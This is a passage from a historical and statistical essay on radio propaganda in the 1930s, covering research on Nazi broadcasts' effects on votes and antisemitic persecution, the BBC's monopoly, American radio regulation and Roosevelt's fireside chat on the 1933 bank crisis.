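Some of the swing may not have come from Nazi persuasion, though. Once the hostile bulletins stopped, some of the voters they had held back might have moved to the party even if the stations had played only concerts. The change between the two elections cannot separate this recovery from the effect of Hitler's speeches. The estimate for March alone is more informative because it compares the level of the Nazi vote in similar districts. That level was higher where reception was good, whereas reception should have made no difference if the stations had merely stopped broadcasting politics. This argument works only if the controls for past voting do not already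 include the effect of the earlier broadcasts.

### Why the persuasion rates are hard to compare

Adena and colleagues estimated a persuasion rate of 9.8% for the pro-Nazi broadcasts, compared with 36.8% for the government's news in 1930. The two percentages refer to different groups of people, so the difference doesn't mean that the republic's officials were almost four times as persuasive as Goebbels and Hitler.

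In 1930 the group was people who would otherwise have voted for the Nazis, about 22.3% of voters. In 1933 it was people who would otherwise have voted against them, about 59.0%. Multiplying each rate by its group gives the share of all listeners who changed their vote:

- 1930: 36.8% × 22.3% ≈ 8.2%
- 1933: 9.8% × 59.0% ≈ 5.8%

So about eight of every hundred voters who listened changed sides in 1930, and about six in 1933. The gap between the two campaigns has shrunk from nearly four to one to about one and a half to one.

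The two groups also differed in how firmly they held their views. Most potential Nazi voters in 1930 were new to the party and probably weakly attached to it. Those still voting against the Nazis in 1933 had resisted them through three parliamentary elections and a slump, and many were Catholics, Social Democrats or Communists with their own newspapers, clubs and unions. The government's news had also been on the air for more than a year before the 1930 election, while the Nazis had five weeks before the 1933 election. But by March 1933 the police were silencing the Nazis' rivals, which should have made persuasion easier. Nobody can separate these influences using only two numbers. Both numbers also depend on the guess that each subscription reached four voters.

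### Arrests, press bans and the Reichstag fire

Much else changed between November and March. Hitler now had the prestige of the chancellorship, and the party could spend more freely. A decree of 4 February let the government ban newspapers and meetings. Hermann Göring, who controlled the police in Prussia, enrolled stormtroopers as auxiliary police. After an arsonist burned down the parliament building on 27 February, the Reichstag Fire Decree suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and allowed detention without charge. The police arrested thousands of Communists in the last week of the campaign.

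Hitler's new prestige, the shock of the fire and the legal force of the decrees reached listeners and non-listeners alike, so comparing districts removes their average effect. The estimate for radio is therefore much smaller than the party's total gain.

The comparison does not control for anything else that affected districts with good reception more than others. Police and stormtroopers concentrated on the big cities and industrial towns where the left was strong, and transmitters also stood near big cities. The bans on Communist and Social Democratic newspapers mattered most where people had been reading them. Göring controlled the police in Prussia, while the Nazis did not yet control the governments of Bavaria and Württemberg. If fear made people abandon left-wing parties in the same places that had good reception, some of the study's estimated effect of radio could be due to terror.

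This problem is more serious for 1933 than for the earlier elections, because the terror was new and started in the same weeks as the Nazi broadcasts. The study's controls for social conditions and past voting help, since they allow it to compare industrial, left-wing districts with each other. Its use of terrain also helps, because stormtroopers had no reason to be less violent in a town where a ridge blocked the radio signal. But the study could not control for the violence directly, because there were no census figures on it.

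National turnout rose from just under 81% in November to nearly 89% in March, which is rough evidence that the terror's main effect was not to keep opponents at home. Fear may still have influenced the vote. Some people may have voted Nazi to protect themselves, and the rise in other groups' turnout could have hidden a fall among Communists.

Some of what looks like a confound was part of how radio worked. Banning a Social Democratic newspaper removed a rival message everywhere, but the stations filled the gap only where people could hear them. Likewise, after the Reichstag fire, listeners heard the government's story of a Communist uprising directly from the government, a few days before the vote. A larger effect of radio in those circumstances is a real effect of broadcasting combined with censorship, so the 2.9 points cannot show what 28 speeches would have achieved in an open campaign.

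### Hitler's speeches without the radio

If Hitler was an exceptionally persuasive speaker, radio might have mattered only because it let more people hear him. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested how persuasive he was in person. They recorded 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. They estimated total attendance at 4.5 million or more, at least 10,000 per appearance on average.

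Hitler did not choose his venues at random, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he did not would mislead. The political scientists first estimated how likely he was to visit each county, using facts such as the number of voters, the party's past results, the distance to the nearest airfield and whether Goebbels had spoken there. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to be visited, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. A county counted as visited if its centre lay within ten kilometres of a speech. They left nearby counties out of the comparison group because people there might have travelled to hear Hitler or talked to those who had.

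Selb and Munzert found that the speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote, except in the April 1932 presidential run-off, which followed a very short, intense and one-sided campaign. That exception fits Lazarsfeld and Merton's argument that propaganda works best when nobody answers it, although it is based on only 21 appearances.

The result weakens Goebbels's claim for the airplane. Hitler made nearly 150 appearances between April and November 1932, and he was more likely to speak near an airfield. But if a visit changed few votes, the airplane cannot have won him many where he landed. It may still have helped him through publicity, since newspapers all over the country reported the flights. The study compares visited and unvisited counties, so it would not detect the effect of publicity that reached both equally.

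This limitation is severe for 1933. Hitler made only 36 appearances between the November 1932 and March 1933 elections, 16 of them for a regional election in the tiny state of Lippe. Selb and Munzert relate the low number to the party's switch from winning votes to repression. His 16 radio appearances suggest another reason, that he no longer needed to visit a town to be heard in it. They also weaken the comparison between counties he visited and counties he did not, because the stations carried his speeches into the latter. Any estimate for March shows at most what his physical presence added for people who could have heard him at home.

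One study finds almost no effect of Hitler's speeches and the other finds that pro-Nazi radio won votes, but the two results are compatible because rallies and radio reached different audiences. People who went to a Nazi rally had chosen to go, and many of them would have voted for the party anyway, while radio reached people who would never have gone. The stations carried news as well as speeches, and by then no opponent could reply on the air. The medium itself probably contributed, because it reached the unconvinced far better than a hall could, but Hitler could use that reach only once he controlled the stations.

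### Whether supervision made capture easy

In *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (2019), the historian Heidi Tworek argues that direct state supervision of radio let the Nazis take over the content of broadcasts as soon as they came to power. She writes that officials such as Bredow feared political news would stir up unrest, so they pushed through reforms in 1926 and 1932 to establish this supervision. Bredow believed it would keep Weimar democracy from failing. In her summary, radio helped the Nazis keep power after the airplane had helped them take it.

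Tworek extends the point beyond radio. In UBC Okanagan's *Interview with Heidi Tworek*, she said that much of the groundwork for Nazi misinformation existed long before the Nazis arrived, and mentioned the news agencies that earlier governments had subsidised. *The Power of the News Media in Germany and Beyond*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's 2019 review of her book *News from Germany*, reports her conclusion that democratic institutions do not necessarily guarantee free and independent news media.

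The events of February 1933 support her claim about speed. Frick put Hitler on the air without a new law, a purchase or a police raid. Germany also had several thousand newspapers, mostly in private hands, which the new government had to ban, threaten or buy. It did not make editors answerable to the state until a law of October 1933. With an election five weeks away, it was important that taking control of radio took days rather than months.

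Her account of the reformers' motives fits 1926 better than 1932. Bredow may have wanted to protect the republic, but Papen and Gayl wanted an authoritarian state, and they took over the stations to help build one. Their reform gave a single ministry control of programmes six months before Hitler took office. Under the earlier arrangement, Frick would have had to deal with supervisory committees on which the states had seats. That would have slowed him, though it might not have stopped him for long, especially in Prussia. The danger seems to have come less from state supervision itself than from giving one minister control of it.

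It is also uncertain how well private ownership would have protected the stations. Hugenberg, the country's most powerful media owner, sat in Hitler's cabinet. Other owners might have sold the party airtime before 1933, which the supervised stations had refused to do. A government willing to suspend civil liberties could also have seized private stations, because transmitters were few and impossible to hide.

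Supervision had also brought a benefit, since the same system had cost the Nazis votes while their opponents controlled it. But the loss of 1930 mattered less than the gain of 1933, because the Nazis were still the second-largest party after the loss, and the gain went to a government that was abolishing elections. A democrat designing the system in 1926 would have had to weigh a moderate advantage while democrats governed against a much worse outcome if they lost office. Tworek's argument is strongest as a reason to consider that second possibility, but it does not show that leaving radio alone would have been safer.

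### How the medium affects who controls it

A defender of the medium-first view can reasonably reply that Frick could take over German radio in a day because it relied on a small number of large transmitters. A technology with thousands of small, independent sources would have been much harder to capture. If so, the medium affects whether anyone can control what people hear, even though it does not set its political direction.

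The economist Chris Edmond (2013) worked out a version of this idea in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*. In his model, citizens decide whether to join an uprising against a regime. They would like to join if it is going to succeed and stay at home if it is not. The regime falls if the share of citizens who join exceeds its strength, θ, which they cannot observe. Each citizen instead receives a message:

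message = θ + a + random noise.

Here *a* is propaganda, which makes the regime look stronger than it is and takes resources to produce. Citizens know the regime may be doing this and allow for it, but they cannot fully correct for it because they cannot tell a strong regime from a weaker one that is manipulating the news heavily. Some therefore stay home when an uprising would have succeeded, and each person who stays home makes success less likely for the rest.

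In the model, new information technology makes the regime more likely to survive if the number of sources stays the same and each becomes clear enough. Clear messages all lie close to θ + a, so the same distortion reaches everybody with little noise. If the number of sources grows, the regime's costs rise and it becomes easier to overthrow, unless controlling many sources costs little more than controlling a few.

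German radio after 1932 was close to that exception. Once a minister controlled the centre, he could add another station or another million listeners at almost no extra cost. The broadcasts of parades and cheering crowds were also the kind of propaganda in the model, because they made the government look strong and popular.

But the model describes a regime facing an uprising, not a party competing for votes, so it fits the months after the election better than the campaign. It also takes as given who controls radio. Economies of scale would have helped Brüning or a Social Democratic chancellor in the same way. They were also partly political, because they depended on earlier German decisions to license a single company in each region, tie the companies together and put one ministry in charge. American radio used the same technology with hundreds of stations under many owners, so the technology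 did not make centralisation inevitable. The reply therefore establishes only that radio was easier to centralise than print.

### The BBC, a monopoly without a takeover

A radio monopoly alone was not enough to put a country's politics in the hands of its government, since Britain had one too and did not go the same way as Germany. The British Broadcasting Corporation held Britain's only broadcasting licence throughout the 1930s. It was also more centralised than German radio had been for most of the Weimar years, with its director-general, John Reith, running it from London. Its audience was large, as Britons held more than five million radio licences by the end of 1932, in a country with fewer people than Germany.

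The BBC began in 1922 as a private company owned by manufacturers of radio sets. At the start of 1927 it became a public corporation under a ten-year royal charter. Five governors were formally responsible for it, and listeners' licence fees paid for it. No minister appointed its producers or approved its scripts as a matter of routine.

The BBC's independence had limits. Ministers chose its governors. Its licence allowed the Postmaster General to forbid a broadcast, government departments to require the BBC to carry their announcements, and the government to take over the stations in an emergency. During the General Strike of 1926, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the BBC. The cabinet declined, but Reith refused to let the leader of the Labour Party speak, and noted in his diary that the government knew it could trust the BBC not to be really impartial.

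The BBC also kept people off the air in peacetime. It repeatedly turned down Churchill's requests to speak against the government's plans for India. It relied heavily on party managers to choose political speakers, which put dissenters like him at a disadvantage. In 1935 it planned talks by Oswald Mosley, the leader of the British Union of Fascists, and Harry Pollitt, the leader of the Communist Party. The Foreign Office objected, and after pressure from ministers the BBC dropped the talks without telling listeners that the government had intervened. The German stations of the 1920s had also avoided controversy and excluded both political extremes.

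No party controlled the BBC. Labour, the main opposition party, had its own broadcasts at general elections. It could also answer the government elsewhere, most obviously in the *Daily Herald*, which sold two million copies a day by 1933. Rival messages still reached the same people, so the BBC's monopoly on broadcasting was not monopolisation in Lazarsfeld and Merton's sense. In Germany, by contrast, the police were closing down the opposition's newspapers and meetings while Hitler was speaking on the radio.

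The British case shows that a radio monopoly is not enough to produce what happened in Germany. It is weaker evidence that the charter protected the BBC, because nobody like Hitler headed a British government in the 1930s and Mosley's party never won a seat in parliament. The charter gave ministers a reason not to interfere and would have made interference more visible, but a prime minister with aims like Hitler's and a loyal majority could have replaced the governors or used the emergency power in the licence.

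## Germany after 1933: how listeners' prior attitudes changed the effect

After March 1933 one party controlled every German station, and listeners across the country heard largely the same political message, but their attitudes to it differed from town to town. Adena and colleagues examined how these differences changed the effect of Nazi radio. They found that antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places where antisemitism was historically high. Where it was historically low, the broadcasts had a negative effect, apparently moving people away from the message.

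### What could replace votes

Election results could no longer show what Germans thought. In November 1933 the Nazi list was the only one on the ballot, and *Audiences of Nazism* gives its share as 92% on a turnout of 96%. In that book's introduction, the historian Ulrike Weckel warns against crediting the rise in the Nazi share since March to the media, because other things had changed as well. The result is also of little use for comparing districts, because when nearly all of them report overwhelming support, the small differences may reflect intimidation or dishonest counting more than opinion.

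Adena and colleagues therefore looked at what people did, and found that radio had no measurable effect on Nazi Party recruitment before 1933 but helped the party recruit members while the dictatorship was establishing itself. By then, people's reasons for joining had changed. The party grew from about 850,000 members in January 1933 to some 2.5 million in May, when it closed its rolls to most newcomers, and many of those who joined were protecting a job or hoping for one. Radio may have converted some of them and only convinced others that the new government would last.

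Acts against Jews are a more direct measure of how people responded to antisemitic propaganda. One such measure is the number of Jews deported from a place before 1942, on the reasoning that most of these deportations followed denunciations by ordinary citizens. But in October 1940 officials deported nearly all the Jews of Baden and the Saar-Palatinate in a single operation, and mass transports began to leave the large cities in autumn 1941. Some of the local variation therefore comes from official decisions rather than denunciations.

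Another measure is the number of letters from each town printed in *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic Nazi weekly. According to History News Network's *Hate Over the Very Long Term*, many of the writers demanded harsher action against Jews or denounced neighbours who still associated with them. The letters were voluntary, so they are good evidence of their writers' attitudes, although the editors chose which to print and the weekly's readers were self-selected.

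The last measure is the pogrom of November 1938, when Nazis attacked synagogues, shops and homes throughout Germany. It is the weakest measure of local opinion, because party leaders ordered the attacks and stormtroopers carried out much of the violence.

### Measuring attitudes that predated the broadcasts

To distinguish receptive towns from unreceptive ones, Adena and colleagues needed evidence of antisemitism from before the stations aired political programs, because the broadcasts might have shaped attitudes measured later.

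Their oldest indicator of antisemitism is whether a town had a pogrom during the Black Death. Between 1348 and 1350, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Voigtländer and Voth recorded which Jewish communities were attacked and found that these pogroms predicted antisemitic violence, Nazi votes, deportations, attacks on synagogues and letters to *Der Stürmer* six centuries later.

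History News Network reports that in the 1920s, attacks on Jews occurred in 18 of 215 places that had a medieval pogrom (8.4%) and in one of 79 places that did not (1.3%). The first rate is more than six times the second, but an attack in one more place in the second group would have halved that ratio.

The second indicator is the far-right vote in the election of May 1924. The Nazi party was banned after Hitler's failed putsch, and its supporters joined other extreme nationalists on a list that campaigned openly against Jews and won 6.5% of the vote. Using this vote assumes that attitudes lasted about a decade, which is far easier to accept than that they lasted six centuries. But the vote also reflects how well the far right had organised in a place, and local organisers could have made later broadcasts more effective regardless of local attitudes towards Jews.

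Inequality of landholding is the least direct of the three measures of prior attitudes. Where a few estates held most of the land, landlords had long dominated local politics, and people may have been more used to authoritarian and nationalist ideas. But unequal landholding is weak evidence of attitudes toward Jews in particular. Large estates were also concentrated in the Protestant east, so differences in religion and region could easily be mistaken for differences in attitude.

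### How an effect can change sign

The statistical test adds a term that lets radio's effect vary with predisposition. In simplified form,

antisemitic acts = usual level + γ × signal strength + δ × (signal strength × predisposition) + other influences.

As in the study of elections, the comparison relies on predicted signal strength. The effect of moving from no reception to full reception is γ + δ × predisposition. If predisposition is 0 for a town without a medieval pogrom and 1 for a town with one, the effect is γ in the first town and γ + δ in the second. The study found opposite effects in the two kinds of town, so γ is negative, and δ is positive and large enough to make γ + δ positive.

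Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is −20% and δ is +50 percentage points. In a town without a pogrom that would otherwise have had ten denunciations, full reception reduces the number to eight. In a town with a pogrom, the two effects add up to +30%, so full reception raises the number from ten to thirteen.

The average effect then depends on how many towns of each kind there are. About 72% of the towns in one version of the pogrom data had a pogrom, which would make the average effect 0.72 × 30% − 0.28 × 20%, or about +16%. If the proportions were reversed, the same broadcasts would reduce denunciations by about 6% on average. An average measured in one country may therefore not apply to another, even if the controller and the programmes are identical.

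A large δ shows that radio had a larger effect in receptive places, but it may still have had no effect in the others. To show that propaganda backfired, γ itself has to be clearly below zero, and the estimate of γ depends on the smaller group of towns. When an indicator takes many values, as the 1924 vote does, the calculation fits a straight line through all the districts, and a steep enough line will fall below zero at the low end even if the true effect levels off at zero. The medieval indicator avoids this problem because it has only two values.

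### Persuasion or coordination

Propaganda can increase persecution without changing anyone's mind. A person who already hates his Jewish neighbours may hold back from attacking them because he fears the police or the disapproval of others. If he hears on the radio that the government approves of such attacks, and knows that everyone else has heard it too, he may conclude that he will not be punished. Economists call this coordination. It depends on listeners knowing that others are hearing the same words, a property of radio that Cantril and Allport had noticed.

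Adena and colleagues infer from the negative effect that coordination cannot fully explain radio's influence. In a town with few antisemites, news that attacks will go unpunished should prompt few extra attacks or none, but it should not reduce the number below what it would have been without radio. For the number to fall, some listeners must have reacted against the message itself, which means that its content was changing attitudes, in this case in the opposite direction from what Goebbels intended.

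This argument counts against the simplest version of coordination, but information can have other effects. Jews also learned from broadcasts what the government intended. Suppose a better radio signal led some Jewish families to leave sooner, wherever they lived, so that fewer Jews remained for neighbours to denounce or officials to deport. Denunciations and deportations would then fall in unreceptive towns, while in receptive towns newly emboldened antisemites could more than offset the reduction. Radio would have opposite effects in the two kinds of town without changing anyone's opinion of Jews. Controlling for the Jewish population in the 1933 census would not remove the problem, because the families left after it was taken.

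Radio might also have helped people who disliked the Nazis to coordinate. They may have learned from broadcasts how dangerous a denunciation had become, and put more pressure on neighbours who were tempted to make one not to.

The different outcomes help a little in choosing between these accounts. Coordination should matter a great deal for public violence, because a mob depends on others turning up, but less for a letter to *Der Stürmer*, whose writer acts alone and mainly has to believe that the authorities will welcome it. A backlash in letters would be better evidence of changed attitudes than a backlash in street attacks. Jews leaving early would also affect the number of letters less than the number of deportations, because a writer could rail against Jews in general. Even so, the negative effect makes persuasion and counter-persuasion likely but does not prove them.

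### What a medieval pogrom measures

The historical pattern also depends on whether the indicators capture antisemitism. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, argue that the medieval one does not. A pogrom in 1349 required both hatred and authorities who took part or failed to stop it. In Regensburg, the mayor, the council and leading citizens kept their promise to protect the Jewish community and turned back the residents who gathered to attack it. Guinnane and Hoffman recount that in Nuremberg a new and indebted council let the killing happen with the emperor's permission. The difference in coding, 0 for Regensburg and 1 for Nuremberg, therefore reflects a difference in government at least as much as one in popular feeling.

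*Negative shocks and mass persecutions* found that cities with higher plague mortality were less likely to persecute their Jews, and that persecution became less likely during severe outbreaks where Jews and Christians depended on each other economically.

If these other causes had no connection with the twentieth century, they would only blur the indicator and make differences between towns harder to detect. Guinnane and Hoffman argue that there was a coincidental connection in Bavaria, where authority was unusually fragmented in the 1340s and the Nazi party started in the 1920s. In May 1928 the party averaged 8.8% in the Bavarian districts in the data and 2.3% elsewhere. They found that 14 of the 16 most extreme observations behind the 1928 voting result were Bavarian, and that the relationship nearly vanished in a median regression, which is less sensitive to extreme cases.

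This suggests another possible explanation for the radio study's result. If towns with medieval pogroms were partly the same towns where the Nazis later had strong local offices, radio may have worked better there because party workers repeated its message. That would be an example of what Lazarsfeld and Merton called supplementation. The explanation that radio worked better because these towns were already more antisemitic would fit their point about existing attitudes.

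In their *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman* (2022), Voigtländer and Voth objected that the criticism was aimed at small subsets of their results. A later *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* compares the estimates with and without Bavaria:

| Outcome | All towns | Without Bavaria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nazi vote, 1928 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Deportations | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* | 0.369 | 0.373 |
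| Synagogue damaged or destroyed, 1938 | 0.124 | 0.135 |

The rows use different scales, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. Voigtländer and Voth call the results "near-identical", which is true of the last three outcomes but not of the Nazi vote, where the estimate halves and is no longer statistically significant. The similarity in the last three rows is fairly reassuring for the radio study, because its results on predisposition concern those kinds of persecution. The result for letters to *Der Stürmer* does not depend on Franconia, in northern Bavaria, even though the paper's publisher, Julius Streicher, was the Nazi leader there.

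The two sides also disagree about deportations. Guinnane and Hoffman dropped the number of Jews as a control because they considered it redundant given total population and the Jewish percentage. The estimate fell only slightly, from 0.142 to 0.135, but its margin of error nearly doubled. In their reply, Voigtländer and Voth dropped the percentage instead and obtained 0.164 with a slightly smaller margin of error. Voigtländer and Voth have the stronger argument, because the number of Jews in a town is the most obvious influence on how many the authorities could deport.

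The answer on November 1938 is weaker. Guinnane and Hoffman point out that historians regard the attacks as a government and party operation that did not reflect local antisemitism. They also ran a placebo test and found that places with a medieval pogrom gave more votes in 1924 to the liberal German Democratic Party, which had strong Jewish support. If medieval pogroms indicate inherited hatred of Jews, they should not predict more votes for such a party.

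### Neighbouring towns and false precision

A more general criticism applies to many studies that link the distant past to the present. In *The standard errors of persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly (2019) opens by asking whether medieval pogroms prefigured Nazi zealotry. He argues that nearby places tend to be alike in religion, wealth, crops and much else. Three hundred towns therefore contain less information than three hundred independent observations, and a calculation that treats the towns as independent will make chance patterns look like strong evidence.

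A simulation shows how serious the problem can be. It scatters 200 sites at random over a square map and gives each site two unrelated characteristics, each of which is similar among close neighbours. Even if the similarity mostly disappears within a tenth of the map's width, about 20% of such maps will show a "significant" relationship between the two characteristics, when only 5% should.

Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. His slides of the same title (2020) list the pogrom study among those he re-examined. He also says there that the usual remedy, grouping places into regions and allowing for similarity within each group, is "not a great idea" because it is hard to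 decide on the groups. This objection also applies to Adena and colleagues, who grouped their districts by electoral region.

The problem could be even more serious for a study of radio. Signal strength follows a geographical pattern because it fades with distance from a transmitter, and the estimate of δ depends on multiplying it by predisposition, which has a geographical pattern too. Any unmeasured trend that followed both patterns could look like an effect of predisposition.

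Guinnane and Hoffman note, however, that many towns with a medieval pogrom lay close to towns without one. They count this against the idea of a lasting local culture, which should have spread as people traded and married across town boundaries. But the same pattern makes a broad regional trend a less likely explanation, and it lets researchers compare neighbouring towns, which share most regional characteristics. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, report that such comparisons still show highly significant persistence, even after a critic's recoding changed about 8% of the pogrom data. They are defending their own work, and their comparisons concern antisemitism, not the effect of radio on it, but the results make it harder to dismiss the medieval indicator as a reflection of regional differences.

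There is reasonably good evidence, not all of it medieval, that Nazi radio had more effect where antisemitism was already strong. The claim that it backfired elsewhere is less secure because it depends on a precise estimate for a smaller group of places and on an indicator that identifies those places correctly.

### Listeners who ignored the message

Albert Speer, Hitler's former armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal that radio and loudspeakers had deprived eighty million people of independent thought. This is an extreme form of the medium-first view, and it was convenient for Speer as a defendant and for millions of other Germans. Weckel argues that historians long accepted such claims because they studied what the propagandists intended and seldom asked what audiences did.

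Listeners could still leave political programmes off or let them play in the background. Before the war they could also tune in to foreign stations, although these did not always criticise the Nazis. German radio guides still printed the foreign stations' programmes and frequencies. The propaganda ministry knew it could lose its audience, so from the end of 1933 it told broadcasters to air more entertainment and make it lighter, so that people would have their sets on when Hitler spoke.

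The ministry's worry suggests that people's prior attitudes influenced both whether they paid attention and how they responded. The study of radio's effects measures how well people in a district could receive the stations, so its estimates combine the two influences. A weak effect in an unreceptive town may mean that people listened and were unmoved, or that they ignored the propaganda. Inattention cannot explain a negative effect, however, because a real backlash requires people to have heard the propaganda, whether by choice or through a neighbour's open window or a communal loudspeaker.

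### What an unreceptive audience could not prevent

In a competitive election, voters repelled by a broadcast could vote against the party behind it. After 1933 they could not vote the government out. They could still resist by not joining the party, not writing to *Der Stürmer* or not informing on a neighbour. Not informing could make a great difference to the neighbour, but none of these choices removed the people who ran the stations, the police and the party.

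Local attitudes did little to restrain the organised attacks of November 1938. According to the reply by Voigtländer and Voth, attackers damaged or destroyed the synagogue in 94% of cases in towns with a medieval pogrom, and in 79% in towns without one, which the indicator treats as more tolerant. A few dozen men with orders could burn down a synagogue if the police did not stop them. Once the mass deportations began in 1941, officials worked from lists and no longer needed neighbours to denounce anyone.

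## The United States: Roosevelt on commercial networks

Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, the day before the German election that gave Hitler's coalition its majority. On 12 March he spoke to the whole country by radio about an emergency, as Hitler had been doing. But Roosevelt's government ran none of the stations that carried him, and their owners were free to sell airtime to his opponents.

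### Private stations under federal licences

In 1926 a federal court ruled that the commerce secretary had no power to assign frequencies, and stations began choosing their own and interfering with one another's signals. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to license stations when this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 replaced that commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept most of the older rules, including two on political speech.

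Under Section 315, a station that let one legally qualified candidate use its microphones had to offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office, and it could not censor what they said. But a station could turn away all candidates, and if it sold the Republicans half an hour, it only had to let the Socialists buy half an hour at the same price. The rule also did not apply to a candidate's supporters, or to an official who was not yet running.

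Section 326 barred the FCC from censoring broadcasts or interfering with free speech on the radio. It placed no such limit on station owners, who could reject a speaker or demand a script in advance unless the speaker was a candidate.

Most stations depended on advertising for income. NBC and CBS sold advertisers a national audience and paid local stations to carry the sponsored programmes. NBC belonged to the Radio Corporation of America and ran two networks. Several large stations formed a third company, Mutual, in 1934. By the FCC's count, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network at the end of 1938.

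### Airtime for the president and for his opponents

The networks gave Roosevelt free time when he asked for it. No law required this, but a presidential talk drew a huge audience and pleased the government that licensed their stations. Radio was especially useful to him because conservatives owned many of the newspapers, whose editors could cut or criticise what he said. *Fireside Chats* (Pedemonte, 2020) describes how Roosevelt's press secretary, Stephen Early, made the talks into events by announcing them well in advance and scheduling them after popular shows, usually between 8 and 10 p.m. Eastern time, so that the whole country could listen.

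Roosevelt gave 30 of these talks, which became known as fireside chats, between 1933 and 1944. His speechwriter Samuel Rosenman recalled that few of Roosevelt's speeches took less than three days to prepare and some took ten (quoted in APM Reports, 2014). Many listeners asked Roosevelt to speak more often, even weekly, but he declined. Frequent broadcasts seem to have made his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, less popular.

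The 1936 election shows how Roosevelt's opponents got airtime. In January Roosevelt delivered his annual message to Congress in the evening instead of at midday, when most people were at work, and the networks broadcast it. Republicans complained that it was a campaign speech, but section 315 gave them no right of reply because he was not yet legally a candidate. They then tried to buy time for *Liberty at the Crossroads*, a series of short plays mocking the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform. NBC and CBS refused, saying that politics should not be dramatised. The Chicago station WGN, which belonged to the fiercely anti-Roosevelt *Chicago Tribune*, broadcast the plays.

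After the party conventions, both major parties bought time on the networks, and the Republicans spent more than the Democrats. The Republican candidate, Governor Alf Landon of Kansas, could address the whole country as Roosevelt could. In October the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg staged a "debate" on CBS with recordings of Roosevelt's earlier promises. CBS had a rule against recordings, and some of its stations cut the programme off while others let it run.

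Smaller parties had a harder time. In March CBS gave 15 minutes to Earl Browder, the leader of the Communist Party, and then gave a Republican congressman time to answer him. Some CBS affiliates would not carry Browder's talk. That autumn, when Browder was running for president, police in Terre Haute, Indiana, arrested him as he arrived to give a speech on a local station.

Roosevelt also gave a fireside chat about drought and jobs on 6 September, two months before the vote. He won 46 of the 48 states, although most daily newspapers opposed him. Radio alone does not explain his win, since the economy had been recovering for three years and listeners could hear Landon on the radio too.

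### The chat of 12 March 1933

The first fireside chat was about banks. More than five thousand had failed in the previous three years, according to Smith's *Fireside Chat*. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed his state's banks to save one in Detroit, and depositors elsewhere rushed to take out their cash. A bank lends or invests most of what people deposit, so even a sound one can fail if everybody wants their money on the same day. Each depositor's best choice therefore depends on whether the others are likely to withdraw.

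Roosevelt closed every bank in the country from Monday 6 March. According to the Library of Congress's *That First Fireside Chat Was All About the Banks* (2023), he extended the closure on 9 March, signed the Emergency Banking Relief Act, and issued an order on 10 March that began the reopening process. On the evening of Sunday 12 March, with the banks still shut, he spoke on the radio for about fifteen minutes.

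He explained what banks do with deposits and why they had closed. Banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, a branch of the central banking system, would start to reopen on Monday. Those in other cities with a recognised clearing house, where banks settle their payments, would follow on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. Only banks that the authorities judged sound would open. He asked listeners to ignore rumours and not to worry if their bank stayed shut on the first day. He also asked them to trust the reopened banks with their savings, which would be safer there "than under the mattress".

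Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, gives weekly figures for currency in circulation, which rises when people hoard cash and falls when they deposit it:

| Week ending | Currency in circulation | State of the banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 February 1933 | $5.47 billion | Before the Michigan closure |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | All closed |
| 15 March | $6.98 billion | First three days of reopening |
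| 22 March | $6.32 billion | Most sound banks open |
| 29 March | $6.07 billion | |
| 7 June | $5.48 billion | |

People had taken out an extra $1.78 billion in four weeks. They returned two-thirds of it ($1.18 billion) by the end of March and almost all the rest by June. On 15 March, the day the stock exchange reopened, the Dow Jones index closed 15.34% above its level before the holiday.

### Why the money came back

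Silber thinks the speech worked because of the law behind it, though many people at the time credited Roosevelt's voice and plain language. The Emergency Banking Act let the Federal Reserve Banks issue new currency against a commercial bank's assets, so a reopened bank could pay any depositor who asked for cash. The Reserve Banks might still have refused to lend against doubtful assets, so on 11 March the Treasury secretary passed on Roosevelt's promise to ask Congress to cover their losses.

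The public did not know about that promise, but the *New York Times* reported that some bankers thought the government was guaranteeing deposits in reopened banks "not officially but morally". In Silber's account, Roosevelt reassured ordinary listeners with simple language and financiers with a reference to the new currency. People who understood banking could have contradicted him on Monday morning but had good reason not to.

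Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, doubt that a guarantee explains what depositors did. Roosevelt had rejected a general guarantee at a press conference on 8 March, and federal deposit insurance did not begin until January 1934. Their study compared the balance sheets of American commercial banks in mid-1932 and mid-1933. Banks that fully reopened in March had about 15% more assets, relative to their starting point, than those that reopened between April and July. The advantage lasted to the end of the decade. Even the late reopeners with the strongest published accounts attracted fewer deposits than the early reopeners with the weakest accounts.

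The banks that reopened early may have grown more simply because they had more time to collect deposits. To check, Jaremski and colleagues looked at state banks that reopened in March with limits on withdrawals. Compared with similar banks that stayed shut until at least April, these banks grew by an extra 5.0%, while banks that reopened without limits grew by an extra 16.6%. Both groups could take new deposits, so the difference suggests that people treated the terms of reopening as a judgment of the bank's soundness.

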